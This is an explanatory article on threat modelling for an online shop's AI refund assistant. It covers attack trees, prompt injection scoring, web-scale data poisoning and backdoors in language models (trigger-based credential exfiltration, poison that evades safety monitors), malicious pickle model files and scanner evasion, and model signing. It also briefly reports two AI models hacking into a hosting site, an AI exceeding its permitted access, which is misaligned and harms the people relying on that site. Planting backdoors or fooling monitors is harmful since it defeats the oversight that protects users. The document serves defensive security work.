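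The results would include the perturbed kettle photograph and instructions written inside an image. The analysts should also consider a flaw in the software that decodes images. Embrace The Red listed that threat for the husky recogniser, proposed a sandbox as the control, and noted that the author had not yet built one.

A higher refund cap, a new tool, a new version of the base model, or a decision to start fine-tuning on customer emails also calls for the same treatment. A rule about settings will not catch outside events, such as a researcher publishing a new attack or the model's publisher losing control of its account. The shop therefore also needs scheduled reviews, perhaps with each new OWASP edition and a quarterly look at ATLAS. Embrace The Red suggests storing threats in the same tracking system as software bugs, each with its current state of mitigation, because an adequate control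 may not stay adequate. An engineer who changes a setting can then find the threats attached to that component.

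## Ranking threats and testing whether the method works

The shop's 14 threats all look worth fixing, but a small company has to choose which to fix first. An attack tree helps it choose by putting the threats that serve one goal on a single diagram. Schneier (1999) explained the method in *Attack Trees* using a safe. The attacker's goal, opening the safe, goes at the top. The ways to do it, such as picking the lock, cutting the safe open or learning the combination, go below, and each divides further until the steps are simple enough to judge. The attacker needs only one of the branches below an OR node, but all of those below an AND node. Overhearing the combination is an AND node, because the attacker has to listen in on the owner and also get the owner to say it.

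The analyst gives each step at the bottom of the tree a value and works upwards. If the values are costs, an OR node takes the cost of its cheapest branch and an AND node takes the sum of its branches. In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the safe's combination. Suppose the owner pays that person better and the price of a bribe rises to $80,000. The attacker can then switch to another method that costs $60,000, presumably hiring thugs, so the raise makes the cheapest such attack only $40,000 more expensive.

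Schneier also drew an attack tree for PGP, an email encryption program whose users worried about the length of their keys. The tree showed that key length hardly mattered, because it was far easier to record what somebody typed than to break the encryption. A team focused on exotic attacks on its model could similarly overlook the risk of a stolen employee password.

### A fraudulent refund in numbers

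An attacker who wants a refund that the shop does not owe has at least two routes. On route A, the attacker uses an email to manipulate the assistant into requesting the refund, and the request then gets past the shop's checks. On route B, the attacker takes over an employee's account and pays the refund from there. Suppose, for illustration, that over a year of attempts the two steps of route A have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5, and the single step of route B has a probability of 0.1. The 0.3 is the chance that at least one malicious email that year gets the assistant to request a refund.

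If the steps are independent, meaning that success at one does not change the odds at another, two rules are enough:

- AND: multiply the probabilities, p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.
- OR: multiply the probabilities of failure and subtract the result from one, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Route A needs both steps, so it succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Either route achieves the goal, so the probability of achieving it is 1 − (1 − 0.15)(1 − 0.1) = 0.235.

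An attack–defence tree adds the defender's moves. *Quantitative Questions on Attack-Defense Trees* (2012) defines it as a tree of attack nodes and defence nodes, in which any node can have a node of the other kind attached to counter it. The shop might attach an approval check, in which an employee reviews every refund the assistant proposes. The attacker might counter by sending so many plausible claims that the employee stops reading them.

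If the check cuts the probability of the second step of route A from 0.5 to 0.05, the probability of route A falls to 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015, and that of the goal falls to 1 − (1 − 0.015)(1 − 0.1), or about 0.114. The check reduces the risk from route A by nine tenths but the total risk by only about half, and nearly all the remaining risk comes from route B.

The shop can also calculate where the next improvement would help most. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey of these methods, describes a 2010 proposal by Roy, Kim and Trivedi that ranks defences by a measure from reliability engineering, Birnbaum's importance. A step's importance is the probability that the attacker reaches the goal if that step always succeeds, minus the probability if it never does. The approval check reduces the importance of the injected email from 0.45 to 0.045, so making the assistant slightly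 harder to manipulate now does a tenth as much to prevent this fraud. The check also raises the importance of the employee's account from 0.85 to 0.985.

The arithmetic goes wrong if two branches share a step. In an example from *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2021), a pickpocket can succeed by skill or by luck, but has to walk next to the victim in either case. If the walk has a probability of 0.5, and skill and luck 0.4 each, an analyst who calculates the branches separately gets 0.2 for each branch and 0.36 for the goal. Counting the walk only once gives the correct probability, 0.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.32. Dependence can also make the true probability higher than the calculated one, as when several defences fail for the same reason.

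### How much the guesses matter

Nobody knows these probabilities. Data on uncommon attacks is scarce, and experts fill the gap in different ways. In *Towards a More Systematic Approach to Secure Systems Design and Analysis*, Miller, Appleby and colleagues (2013) asked 39 security experts to assess the same realistic system independently. Individual ratings varied, but combining them produced a coherent view. That is a good reason to pool several experts' ratings, although experts can agree on a number and still be wrong.

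The usual reply is that ranking threats and comparing defences require less precision than predicting losses. We can test this with the refund tree. Suppose the shop can afford either the approval check or a stronger staff login, but not both. The stronger login would cut the probability of route B from 0.1 to 0.01. The table gives the probability of a fraudulent refund for three guesses about the injected email.

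| Chance that an injected email works | No new control | Approval check | Stronger login | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.145 | 0.105 | 0.060 | 0.015 |
| 0.3 | 0.235 | 0.114 | 0.159 | 0.025 |
| 0.9 | 0.505 | 0.141 | 0.456 | 0.055 |

The reply is partly right. The better choice depends on the guess, but only on whether it is above or below 0.2, where the two controls are equally good. The shop can probably tell which. Attackers can rehearse on the public base model and try many wordings in a year, so a figure above 0.2 seems much more likely, and the approval check should come first. If the shop can afford both controls, it hardly needs the estimate. However, the assumed effects of the controls are also guesses and should be checked the same way, and none of this justifies quoting 0.235 to an insurer.

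### Borrowing scores from known flaws

Another response to the lack of data is to reuse scores that security staff have already given to software flaws. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of these flaws from 0 to 10, and public databases hold scores for many of them. Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, attached such scores to attack–defence trees for a medical assistant built on a language model. The assistant answers patients and clinicians, reads health records and calls outside tools such as translators. The study used one tree for each of three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking records and blocking access to them.

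Nagaraja and Bahsi split each path into a precondition, which gives the attacker a foothold, and an execution step, which uses it. For prompt injection, the precondition might be a stolen login and the execution step a malicious prompt. They matched each step to a comparable known flaw and used that flaw's exploitability score. The score is 8.22 multiplied by four factors: how close the attacker has to be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a legitimate user has to take part. The highest possible score is 3.89, for a simple attack that works over a network and needs no privileges or user involvement.

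They gave each OR node the highest score among its branches and each AND node the lowest, reasoning that the hardest step determines the difficulty. They did not multiply scores along a path. Harm is added only once, at the goal, where a serious effect on one of confidentiality, integrity or availability adds 3.60. A path with the maximum score of 3.89 before harm is added therefore totals 7.49, which rounds up to 7.5.

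Of the 15 main branches, 13 scored exactly 7.5, so the ranking is not much use for choosing what to fix first. Nagaraja and Bahsi acknowledge the clustering and attribute it to their choice of attack surfaces that are reachable over a network and goals that each have one dominant kind of harm. They see more value in comparing defences, as they did for prompt injection.

| Defence against prompt injection | Exploitability | Final score |
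|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| Tie sessions to known devices | 2.84 | 6.5 |
| Harden every precondition | 1.62 | 5.3 |
| Guardrails on prompts only | 2.22 | 5.9 |
| Harden every precondition and require human approval | 1.62 | 5.3 |

On these figures, human approval adds nothing once the preconditions are hard. Nagaraja and Bahsi say the method helps teams avoid "double-paying" for controls, though they would still keep approval as a last resort for high-impact actions. But approval adds nothing here because the method scores a path by the minimum across its steps, so a path with two hard steps is no harder than a path with one. If the scores were probabilities, this rule would be right only when success at the harder step guaranteed success at the easier one. If the steps were independent, a human check would lower the probability of any path it covers.

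The result also depends on whether the system has preconditions to harden. The shop invites all its customers to write to the assistant, so an attacker gains a foothold without effort, and only the execution step can hold them back. Under the same rules, guardrails alone would bring the shop's score to 5.9, and adding human approval, which was superfluous at the hospital, would lower it to 5.3.

Other choices in the method also need care. When half the preconditions are simple and half are complex, the method treats the next step as complex. Nagaraja and Bahsi call this conservative, although it lowers the score. Logging and alerts leave the score unchanged because they limit the damage after an attack instead of making it harder. Most importantly, Nagaraja and Bahsi assumed the effect of every control and did not test the assistant against attacks. Much of the comparison depends on the assumption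 that guardrails turn prompt injection from a simple attack into a complex one, so a shop would want that effect measured.

### What analysts find and miss

Scoring methods can rank only the threats that analysts have identified, so researchers also measure how well analysts find them. They use precision, the share of reported threats that are correct, and recall, the share of existing threats that the analysts report. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, had 41 master's students in ten teams apply STRIDE to a digital newspaper system. Precision averaged 0.81 and recall 0.36, so most of what the teams reported was correct, but they missed nearly two thirds of the threats. Another 16 students analysed a version with login and access controls and did about as well, with precision of 0.76 and recall of 0.31.

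Results varied widely around the averages. One team missed 2 of 55 applicable threats and another missed 52 of 60. Time does not explain the difference, since teams that worked longer did not find more correct threats. Questionnaire answers and discussions at the exam suggested that students did not realise how much they had missed. An organisation that models its threats once, with one small team, could therefore trust a list with large gaps and not know it.

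Two experts worked out the applicable threats from a published STRIDE catalogue, so recall here means agreement with that catalogue. Overlooking a listed threat lowers recall even if the threat might never matter in practice, while missing a serious threat that isn't in the catalogue has no effect on it.

Precision has been lower in other experiments. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, gave 45 students about two hours to analyse a home monitoring system, mostly in pairs. Average precision was 0.40 for those who went through the diagram element by element and 0.43 for those who went through it interaction by interaction. In the original experiment, with 110 students in larger teams, the averages were 0.62 and 0.58. Neither experiment found a significant difference between the variants in precision or in correct threats per hour. The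 original found a significant difference in recall, which Mbaka and Tuma did not measure, so the choice of variant may still affect how many threats the shop overlooks. Strict marking explains part of the drop in precision. Any threat without a proper description counted as wrong, and one pair got 63 of its 70 threats wrong.

Students in both experiments reported few repudiation and elevation-of-privilege threats, partly because STRIDE pairs those categories with fewer kinds of element. Still, an injected instruction that triggers a refund is an elevation of privilege, so the shop should give that category extra time.

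All these participants were students, and professionals may do better. The experiments also used conventional systems, so they did not test how well people find attacks on a learned component.

### Language models as analysts

Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, tested two tools on two applications deliberately built with known flaws, so that they did not have to rely on an expert's list of threats. They gave each tool the applications' diagrams and descriptions, then counted how many of the flaws the resulting threats covered. The tools were their own ThreMoLIA, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, and the Microsoft Threat Modeling Tool, which works from a fixed library of threats.

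ThreMoLIA covered 65 of the 70 flaws, and Microsoft's tool covered 39. One of the applications was a banking application with an AI customer-support feature, much like the shop's assistant. Microsoft's tool missed all ten flaws in that feature, while the best ThreMoLIA configurations found all ten. A team that generates its threat list with a conventional tool could therefore overlook the entire AI part of its system.

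The headline comparison overstates ThreMoLIA's advantage because, for the bank, it merges the results of two configurations that had extra documentation. With only the diagram and basic description, ThreMoLIA covered 53 of the 70 flaws, still clearly better than 39. But Adamov and colleagues did not count false positives, and they counted a flaw as covered if a single threat described it or the condition that made it exploitable. This scoring favours a tool that produces a very long list. They also worried that GPT-5 had seen the applications in training, and renamed both to reduce the risk.

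Comparisons with human analysts have been less favourable. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six tools with the work of novices and experts on two systems that use biometric login. The tools' threats somewhat resembled the human ones, but the tools performed poorly, particularly on expert-level threats. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested three models on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models produced some plausible threats missing from the reference lists, but their output lacked the depth and reliability of expert work. According to *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026), an earlier study of mobile networks by AbdulGhaffar and colleagues found that models confused the viewpoint from which a threat should be described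 and had trouble with secondary threats.

Newer models outperform the ones in these trials, so the gap with experts has probably narrowed. Mollaeefar and colleagues found that the underlying model's reasoning ability affected results about as much as the way the tool prompted it.

It is less clear whether better lists of threats help people judge which threats are valid. According to *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models for security threat* (2024), none of the earlier experiments it reviewed had investigated how to help people make that judgement. The shop could reasonably have its staff write their own list first, then ask a model what is missing and require a concrete attack path for every addition.

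### Threat modelling at work

In the best-known field trial, reported in *The Battle for New York*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues introduced formal threat modelling at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city's computer systems. According to Mbaka and Tuma, 25 practitioners took part, using a technique that began as a military strategy. Participants received less than two hours of training and produced 147 distinct ideas for reducing risk, according to the paper's slides. Over 120 days, the organisation blocked hijackings of five privileged accounts, fixed three vulnerabilities in public web servers and stopped 541 intrusion attempts.

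These results concern real attacks, so they are more persuasive than classroom marks. However, Stevens and colleagues did not compare the technique with another, and they note that participants may have behaved as they thought the researchers wanted. It is also unclear from the count of 541 how many of those attempts the old defences would have stopped.

Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues (2024) studied everyday use in *Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations*, interviewing 13 practitioners from seven large organisations in 2022 and 2023. All considered threat modelling important, which is unsurprising because all had security roles and the researchers had asked for people directly involved in it. Many valued it as much for teaching developers to think about attacks as for finding threats. Most wanted developers to take it up willingly and feared that a compulsory exercise would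 become box-ticking, and one warned that developers would stop writing things down.

Acting on the results was harder. Follow-up was mostly improvised and usually left to the development team, though the security team pursued some severe issues. Incident responders, who know which weaknesses attackers currently exploit, rarely had time to attend. Penetration testers, who attack an organisation's systems at its request, tended to find threats that a team had already identified but never fixed.

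## Protecting training data and reference data

Three of the shop's 14 threats involve tampering with data: poisoned examples, flipped labels and a doctored help page. The first two affect training data, and any fault they cause stays in the model's weights until the shop trains or installs another version. The third affects reference data, the help pages in the retrieval store. A change to a help page can affect the next reply, but the shop can undo it quickly.

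### Who can alter the data

| Step | Data | Who can alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Web pages on which the publisher trained the base model | Site owners, commenters, wiki editors, buyers of lapsed web addresses |
| Curation | The publisher's cleaned dataset | The publisher's staff and suppliers |
| Reuse of emails | Customer messages that become fine-tuning examples | Any customer |
| Labelling | Notes on whether a refund was justified | Support staff |
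| Storage | The fine-tuning set before the next training run | Administrators, or anyone with their passwords |
| Retrieval | The help-page index | Page editors and the program that builds the index |

The shop has no control over the first two steps, so it can only choose a publisher that documents its data and then test the model it downloads. From the third step onwards it decides what to accept, although strangers still write part of its training data by sending emails.

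Poisoning can make a model worse in general or give it a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. If a dishonest employee marks hundreds of unjustified refunds as justified, the assistant becomes too generous with everybody, and a test on 200 old claims with known outcomes would probably reveal it. An assistant with a backdoor might judge claims correctly until an email mentions a lavender teapot, and then approve whatever the customer asks for. It would pass the same test because none of the 200 claims mentions a lavender teapot.

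### From the open web into a training set

Early research on poisoning mostly assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows two ways an outsider could gain that ability.

The first attack exploits the fact that many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions. Users download the pictures themselves, sometimes years later. By then some owners have let their domain names lapse, and whoever buys a lapsed name decides which picture appears at the old address. For $60, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the LAION-400M dataset, or about 40,000 images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images in each of the ten datasets Carlini and colleagues examined. Older datasets were more exposed because more of their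 domains had lapsed.

The second attack targets the periodic copies of Wikipedia that many developers train on. The copying program visits articles in a documented order, so an attacker can predict when it will reach a given article and edit the article just before then. Volunteers usually revert vandalism within minutes, but by then the copy already contains the malicious edit. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack of either kind. They warned the maintainers, who added the recommended integrity checks to six of the ten datasets.

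Comment sections offer a broader route, since the attacker doesn't have to buy anything or guess the timing. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how many planted comments would reach a training set. They detected comments on 3.4% of the web pages they sampled. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments they inserted into saved copies of such pages, and 5.5% of those survived the filters of an open data pipeline. Together, these rates give about 0.13% of all pages, which is more documents than Wikipedia contributes to the same training data. Planted comments had no significant effect on whether a page survived the filters. Advertisements would not work, because crawlers that save text don't capture their content.

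### How many documents an attacker needs

Researchers used to measure poisoning as a share of the training data, which made large models seem hard to poison. If an attack required 0.1% of the data, an attacker would need 260 million poisoned tokens for a model trained on 260 billion.

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Larger models got proportionally more clean data, but the number of poisoned documents was fixed at 100, 250 or 500. These documents were meant to teach a model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. For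 the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. In fine-tuning experiments, the number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the amount of clean data grew a hundredfold.

This is good evidence that adding clean data doesn't protect a model by itself, but weaker evidence that 250 documents would be enough to backdoor a commercial assistant. Gibberish is easy to teach, the largest model was small by commercial standards, and the team did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

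Graf and colleagues combined the 2025 study's figure of 250 poisoned documents with their own inclusion rate of 0.13%. By that estimate, an attacker would have to post on about 190,000 pages, which is feasible for automated software. But those documents averaged 1,680 tokens and the comments in Graf's study averaged fewer than 40 words, so the attack is probably harder than the estimate suggests.

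Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, traced a backdoor from pretraining data to a working agent. They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. The backdoor makes the agent download and run an attacker's program. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The two smaller agents did so on 51.9% and 13.1%. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the largest agent did so on only 10.5%.

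However, 0.1% in this experiment was about 500,000 documents. With the rare trigger and 2,500 documents, ten times as many as in the 2025 study, the backdoor worked only 1.4% of the time in a single training run. The number of documents an attacker needs seems to depend heavily on the behaviour and the trigger, so 250 shouldn't be treated as a general requirement.

Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with size. Their poison made models favour one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault. In their largest model, preference for the attacker's brand was 19 percentage points above normal after the first stage of training, but only 2.6 points above after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect. One possible explanation is that clean instruction data corrects a general bias because it contains many ordinary questions,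 but does not remove a backdoor because it never contains the trigger. Neither study tested this directly.

The experiment closest to the shop's case is on fine-tuning. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built agents that send the user's credentials to an attacker once the system date reaches a chosen year, while their replies mention only the legitimate work. In 161 training runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up nearly half the data. With about 1,000 or more, backdoors often took hold.

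Because the threshold is an absolute number, a simple control is to limit how many training examples the shop accepts from each account. If the limit is five, an attacker who needs 750 examples has to run 150 accounts. The shop should not assume that fewer than 750 is safe, though, since the threshold comes from one behaviour in one small model.

### Data that passes inspection

The controls are harder to design when harmful data looks harmless. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model is one that acts against its developers' intentions.

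*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that training models on false facts can have this effect. Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, and a language model that scored the examples for harm flagged at most 1.2%.

Those datasets were not designed to evade detection, but Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested deliberate evasion in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*. They told a Claude model to write training data that would misalign a small research model and still pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude succeeded when given enough attempts. The test deliberately favoured Claude by letting it practise against the monitor, and Anthropic treats screening as only one of several defences. Still, any company that lets a data supplier resubmit rejected batches without limit gives the supplier some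 of the same opportunity to practise.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned examples that are especially difficult for data reviewers because they do little on their own but create a backdoor once a developer adds clean data of the same kind. In one experiment, adding clean data raised the share of triggered replies showing the hidden behaviour from 0% to 72%. In another, it raised the share of misaligned replies under the trigger from 6.7% to 15.7%, compared with 4.3% for the original model. Clarke and colleagues think the contrast with clean examples teaches the model to connect the behaviour with the trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues similarly found that their backdoors usually stayed inactive on ordinary requests when there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, but often activated on such requests when there were fewer.

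Clarke and colleagues used small models and purpose-built data, so it is unclear how often this would happen by accident or in a large model. Even so, a supplier's batch that looks harmless in a trial run may not be harmless in the final mixture, so the shop should test the model it trains on the complete set, which takes little extra work.

### Defences before training

The first defence is a record of where each example came from, who labelled it and when the shop collected it. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists data governance and provenance (the recorded origin of data) as a control in all four of its phases, from design to operation. Such a record does not stop anyone from submitting bad data, but an employee who finds one suspicious example can use it to pull out everything else from the same account, labeller or week. Records also help with data collected from the web. Graf and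 colleagues suggest treating pages with open comment forms as riskier, and comparing copies of the same page from different dates to see what visitors have added.

Next, the shop can freeze each version of the dataset and record its hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. If anyone changes even one label, the new hash won't match the recorded one. This would have exposed the pictures swapped in through lapsed domains, provided that the dataset's maintainers had published hashes of the originals. It would not expose the timed edits to Wikipedia, because the maintainers would compute the hash from a copy that was already poisoned. For those edits, Carlini and colleagues proposed other remedies, such as visiting articles in random order or delaying new edits until moderators have had time to revert them. Hashes also raise false alarms, because an image's hash changes even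 if a website only resizes it. And they are useless if the person who alters the data can also replace the recorded hash, so the shop should keep the data and the hash under different accounts.

Write access determines who can change the data. At the shop, support staff could add a label but not edit the email it refers to, and only one program, running under its own account, could add approved examples to the training set. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, recommend separation of duties, approval steps and audit logs to guard against insiders. These controls stop an employee from quietly flipping 1,000 labels, but they don't stop a customer from poisoning the data, because customers' emails reach the training set by the approved route.

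Filtering training data removes duplicates, spam and openly harmful text, and is worth doing for that alone. It is less effective against deliberate poisoning, because the attacker needs only a fixed number of documents to get through. If 250 are enough and a filter removes 90% of the poison, the attacker can plant 2,500. Hu and colleagues conclude that filters would need to catch nearly all the poison. They also found that poison written as ordinary prose worked better than imitation chat transcripts, which are easier to filter out.

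Newer methods assess a training example by its likely effect on the model instead of its content. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) uses the change that each example would make to the weights during training, since examples with very different content can cause similar changes. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) has a language model judge whether training on many rows like a given one would push a model towards misbehaviour. This is better than checking whether the row contains anything offensive, but it still requires knowing which misbehaviour to look for. *Knowingly Wrong* tested a detector that measures data against a list of traits such as "evil". The detector did not indicate how badly the data would misalign the model, and it cannot screen for failures missing from the list.

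The last precaution before training is to separate the training environment from the live service. The fine-tuning job reads one frozen copy of the data after checking its hash, and it has no access to the order database or the refund tool. The live assistant cannot write to the training set, so an attacker who takes over the assistant cannot use it to poison the next model. The separation does not protect against poison already in the frozen copy.

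### Tests and a clean version to restore

Tests after training can catch general damage and, as *Knowingly Wrong* points out, broad misalignment, even if filters missed the data that caused it. But they may not catch misalignment early. In OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), misaligned answers did not appear until the share of bad fine-tuning data reached somewhere between 25% and 75%. A signal inside the model was active at 5%, when ordinary tests still found nothing. A company with access to its model's weights could in principle watch for such signals, though it would need specialist staff.

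Backdoors are much harder to find this way. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models of Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, and the clean one scored 58.3%. Pallakonda and colleagues also found that standard benchmarks do not separate poisoned models from clean ones. Three other checks did:

- A monitor that examines every tool call before it runs caught all the malicious calls and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones. All the malicious calls carried the same payload, so its performance against other attacks is unknown.
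- Sampling many answers with the randomness turned up made the hidden behaviour leak out without the trigger. This requires the weights and a way to recognise a bad tool call.
- An audit compared the suspect model's weights with those of a clean model trained by the same recipe. Few users of a downloaded model have the recipe.

The shop has the procedure for its own fine-tuning, so it could train a second model using only examples from its most trusted sources and compare the two models. It can also run the first check, and its refund code already does part of this by verifying the order and the amount.

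If a test finds a problem, the obvious repair is more training on good data, but the evidence that this works is mixed. In the OpenAI study, 35 steps of training on correct health advice reduced misaligned answers to 0.5%. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a model trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 good examples gave misaligned answers to standard questions only 0.1% of the time, but it still misbehaved substantially on two of the eight questions when the prompt resembled the original coding data. Tests should therefore include prompts in the same format as the training examples, and a low score after retraining shouldn't count as proof that the problem is fixed.

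Returning to a version from before the poisoning is safer. The shop needs the earlier weights, the matching dataset and the source records so that it can remove the suspect examples and fine-tune again. This works only if the shop can tell when the poisoning happened, which is another reason to record when each example came in. If the problem is in the base model, the shop has no clean version of its own and has to switch to a different model. Somebody may also have tampered with the downloaded files, which calls for other checks.

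### The retrieval store is a live input

ETSI defines data poisoning as an attack on training datasets, so the definition excludes doctored help pages. A team using it could protect its fine-tuning set but leave the help pages open to every employee with a website login. Yet the retrieval store is in some ways the easier target. If the search program selects it, a single page that promises refunds without a return is enough, and the attacker doesn't need 250 documents or a training run.

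The shop should therefore treat the store as part of the running system, with its own write controls. Only the indexing program can write to it, and the assistant has read-only access. The program takes pages from a short list of approved sources, and a second employee has to approve any change to a page about refunds, returns or payment. The shop records the hash of each page that employee approves, and the indexing program rejects the page if its hash no longer matches. Without this check, somebody could change the text between approval and indexing, as in the lapsed-domain attack.

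Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also recommend provenance labels and freshness checks for retrieved text. A label shows which page a passage came from and who approved it, so an employee can trace a strange reply to its source. A freshness check removes outdated text, such as last year's returns policy, which can cost the shop as much as a forged one.

Write controls cannot catch a false statement that an authorised editor writes and a careless colleague approves. They also do little about content the shop has to accept from outside. If the shop later adds product reviews to the data store so that the assistant can answer questions about quality, every reviewer can write to that data store. The shop could keep reviews in a separate index that the assistant never consults for refunds, but a review may also contain hidden instructions, which write controls cannot reliably keep out.

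Reference data is quicker to repair than training data, but the repair is easy to leave incomplete. The index holds its own copies of passages, so correcting a page on the website may not correct the assistant's answers. The shop has to rebuild the index from the last approved versions and then search its logs for replies that used the bad passage. It should also check whether any of those replies have since become fine-tuning examples, which would put the false policy in the training data as well.

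## Protecting model files and components from others

Even with clean training data, the shop depends on other people's files: the base model, the software that runs it and dozens of smaller packages. It also holds fine-tuned weights that somebody might want to steal. It therefore has to control which files it brings in and keep its weights from leaking. Incoming files are the greater danger for a company that uses a public model.

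### Model files that can run code

Model weights are often stored in a very common format called pickle, and a pickle file is a small program. Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving objects, and PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has long relied on it. The file holds a sequence of operations that rebuild the saved object when Python loads it. Some of those operations import a function by name and call it. Legitimate files use them to recreate the structures that hold the weights, but an attacker can make the file call a function that runs commands instead. The commands run while the file is loading, before anyone uses the model.

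Developers have known about this weakness for years but still use the format. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites an estimate that 80% of openly shared models used pickle-based formats in 2023. Downloads of pickle models from Hugging Face, a public site that hosts about 2.7 million models, rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion a month in the two years to March 2025.

The safetensors format removes the cause of the problem. A safetensors file contains a short header, which gives the name, shape and position of each array of numbers, followed by the numbers. The format cannot express a function call, so the loader has nothing to run. The 2023 joint guide asked for this kind of repair.

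The program that reads the file may still have bugs, and the weights may contain a backdoor. The download may also include other files, and Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list unsafe model code, malicious adapters (small add-on sets of weights) and altered tokenizers (the components that split text into tokens). A package can also offer the same model in several formats, which *PickleBall* (2025) had to account for in its measurements, and a carelessly written loading script may pick the pickle version. The shop should configure its loader to accept only safetensors and to refuse any code that comes with the model. If a model exists only as a pickle, an engineer can convert it once, in a sandbox with no credentials or network connection.

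### What scanning misses

Scanners are the most widely deployed protection for pickle files. Static scanners read a file's operations without running them and compare the imported functions with lists of permitted or forbidden ones. Dynamic scanners load the file in a restricted environment and monitor what it does. This takes more computing power and can miss behaviour that doesn't appear during the test.

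Lists of functions are a weak basis for scanning because Python has so many functions. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) calls the lists behind Hugging Face's scanner inherently incomplete. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) point to more than 100 public packages that can execute code. They built three new attacks and tested them on ten scanners and four model-sharing sites. One attack had an evasion rate of 63% across the scanners. It also got past PyTorch's restricted loader, which is on by default and is supposed to allow only approved functions.

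That figure covers attacks designed to evade scanners, so it does not mean that scanners miss 63% of all malicious files. Pradhan and colleagues give an example in which six of eight scanners detected a slightly older attack. Known malicious models also seem to be rare. One research team scanned about 760,000 models on Hugging Face and found 91 malicious ones, or roughly one in 8,000. Another scanned 12,793 and found 14, or about one in 900. Neither count includes files that escaped detection. A scan takes little effort and catches careless attackers, but a clean result is not a good enough reason to load a pickle file from an unknown source.

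### Signing a model, step by step

A scanner looks for signs of harm in a file. A digital signature lets the shop check who vouched for the file and whether anyone has changed it since. The procedure for a downloaded model has four steps:

1. The publisher computes the hash of every file in the model, including the configuration and the tokenizer.
2. The publisher puts the file names and hashes in a list and signs the list with a private key. One signature then covers the whole model, so nobody can swap a single file unnoticed.
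3. The publisher releases the signature with the model.
4. The shop checks that the signature belongs to the publisher, recomputes the hashes of its downloaded files and compares them with the list. It loads the model only if everything matches and there are no extra files.

The last step has to come before loading, since a malicious pickle file would already have run by the time a later check failed.

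Standard tools for signing models are recent. Google (2023) proposed applying existing methods for signing software to models. In April 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool that signs models of any format or size. Engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer built it as part of a project by OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation. Publishers can sign with ordinary key pairs, their own certificates or Sigstore, which ties a signature to an online identity, such as a company account, and records it in a public log. With Sigstore, publishers have no long-lived key to lose and can search the log for signatures in their name that they did not make.

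Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows that the person who verifies a model has to state whose signature to expect. They should get the signer's identity from somewhere other than the download page. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the page can replace the model, sign the replacement and name themselves as the signer.

Signatures also protect against a compromised hosting site. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a model-hosting site, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI says two of its models went rogue and hacked another tech* (2026). An intruder on such a site could replace a model's files but not forge the publisher's signature, because the site never holds the publisher's key.

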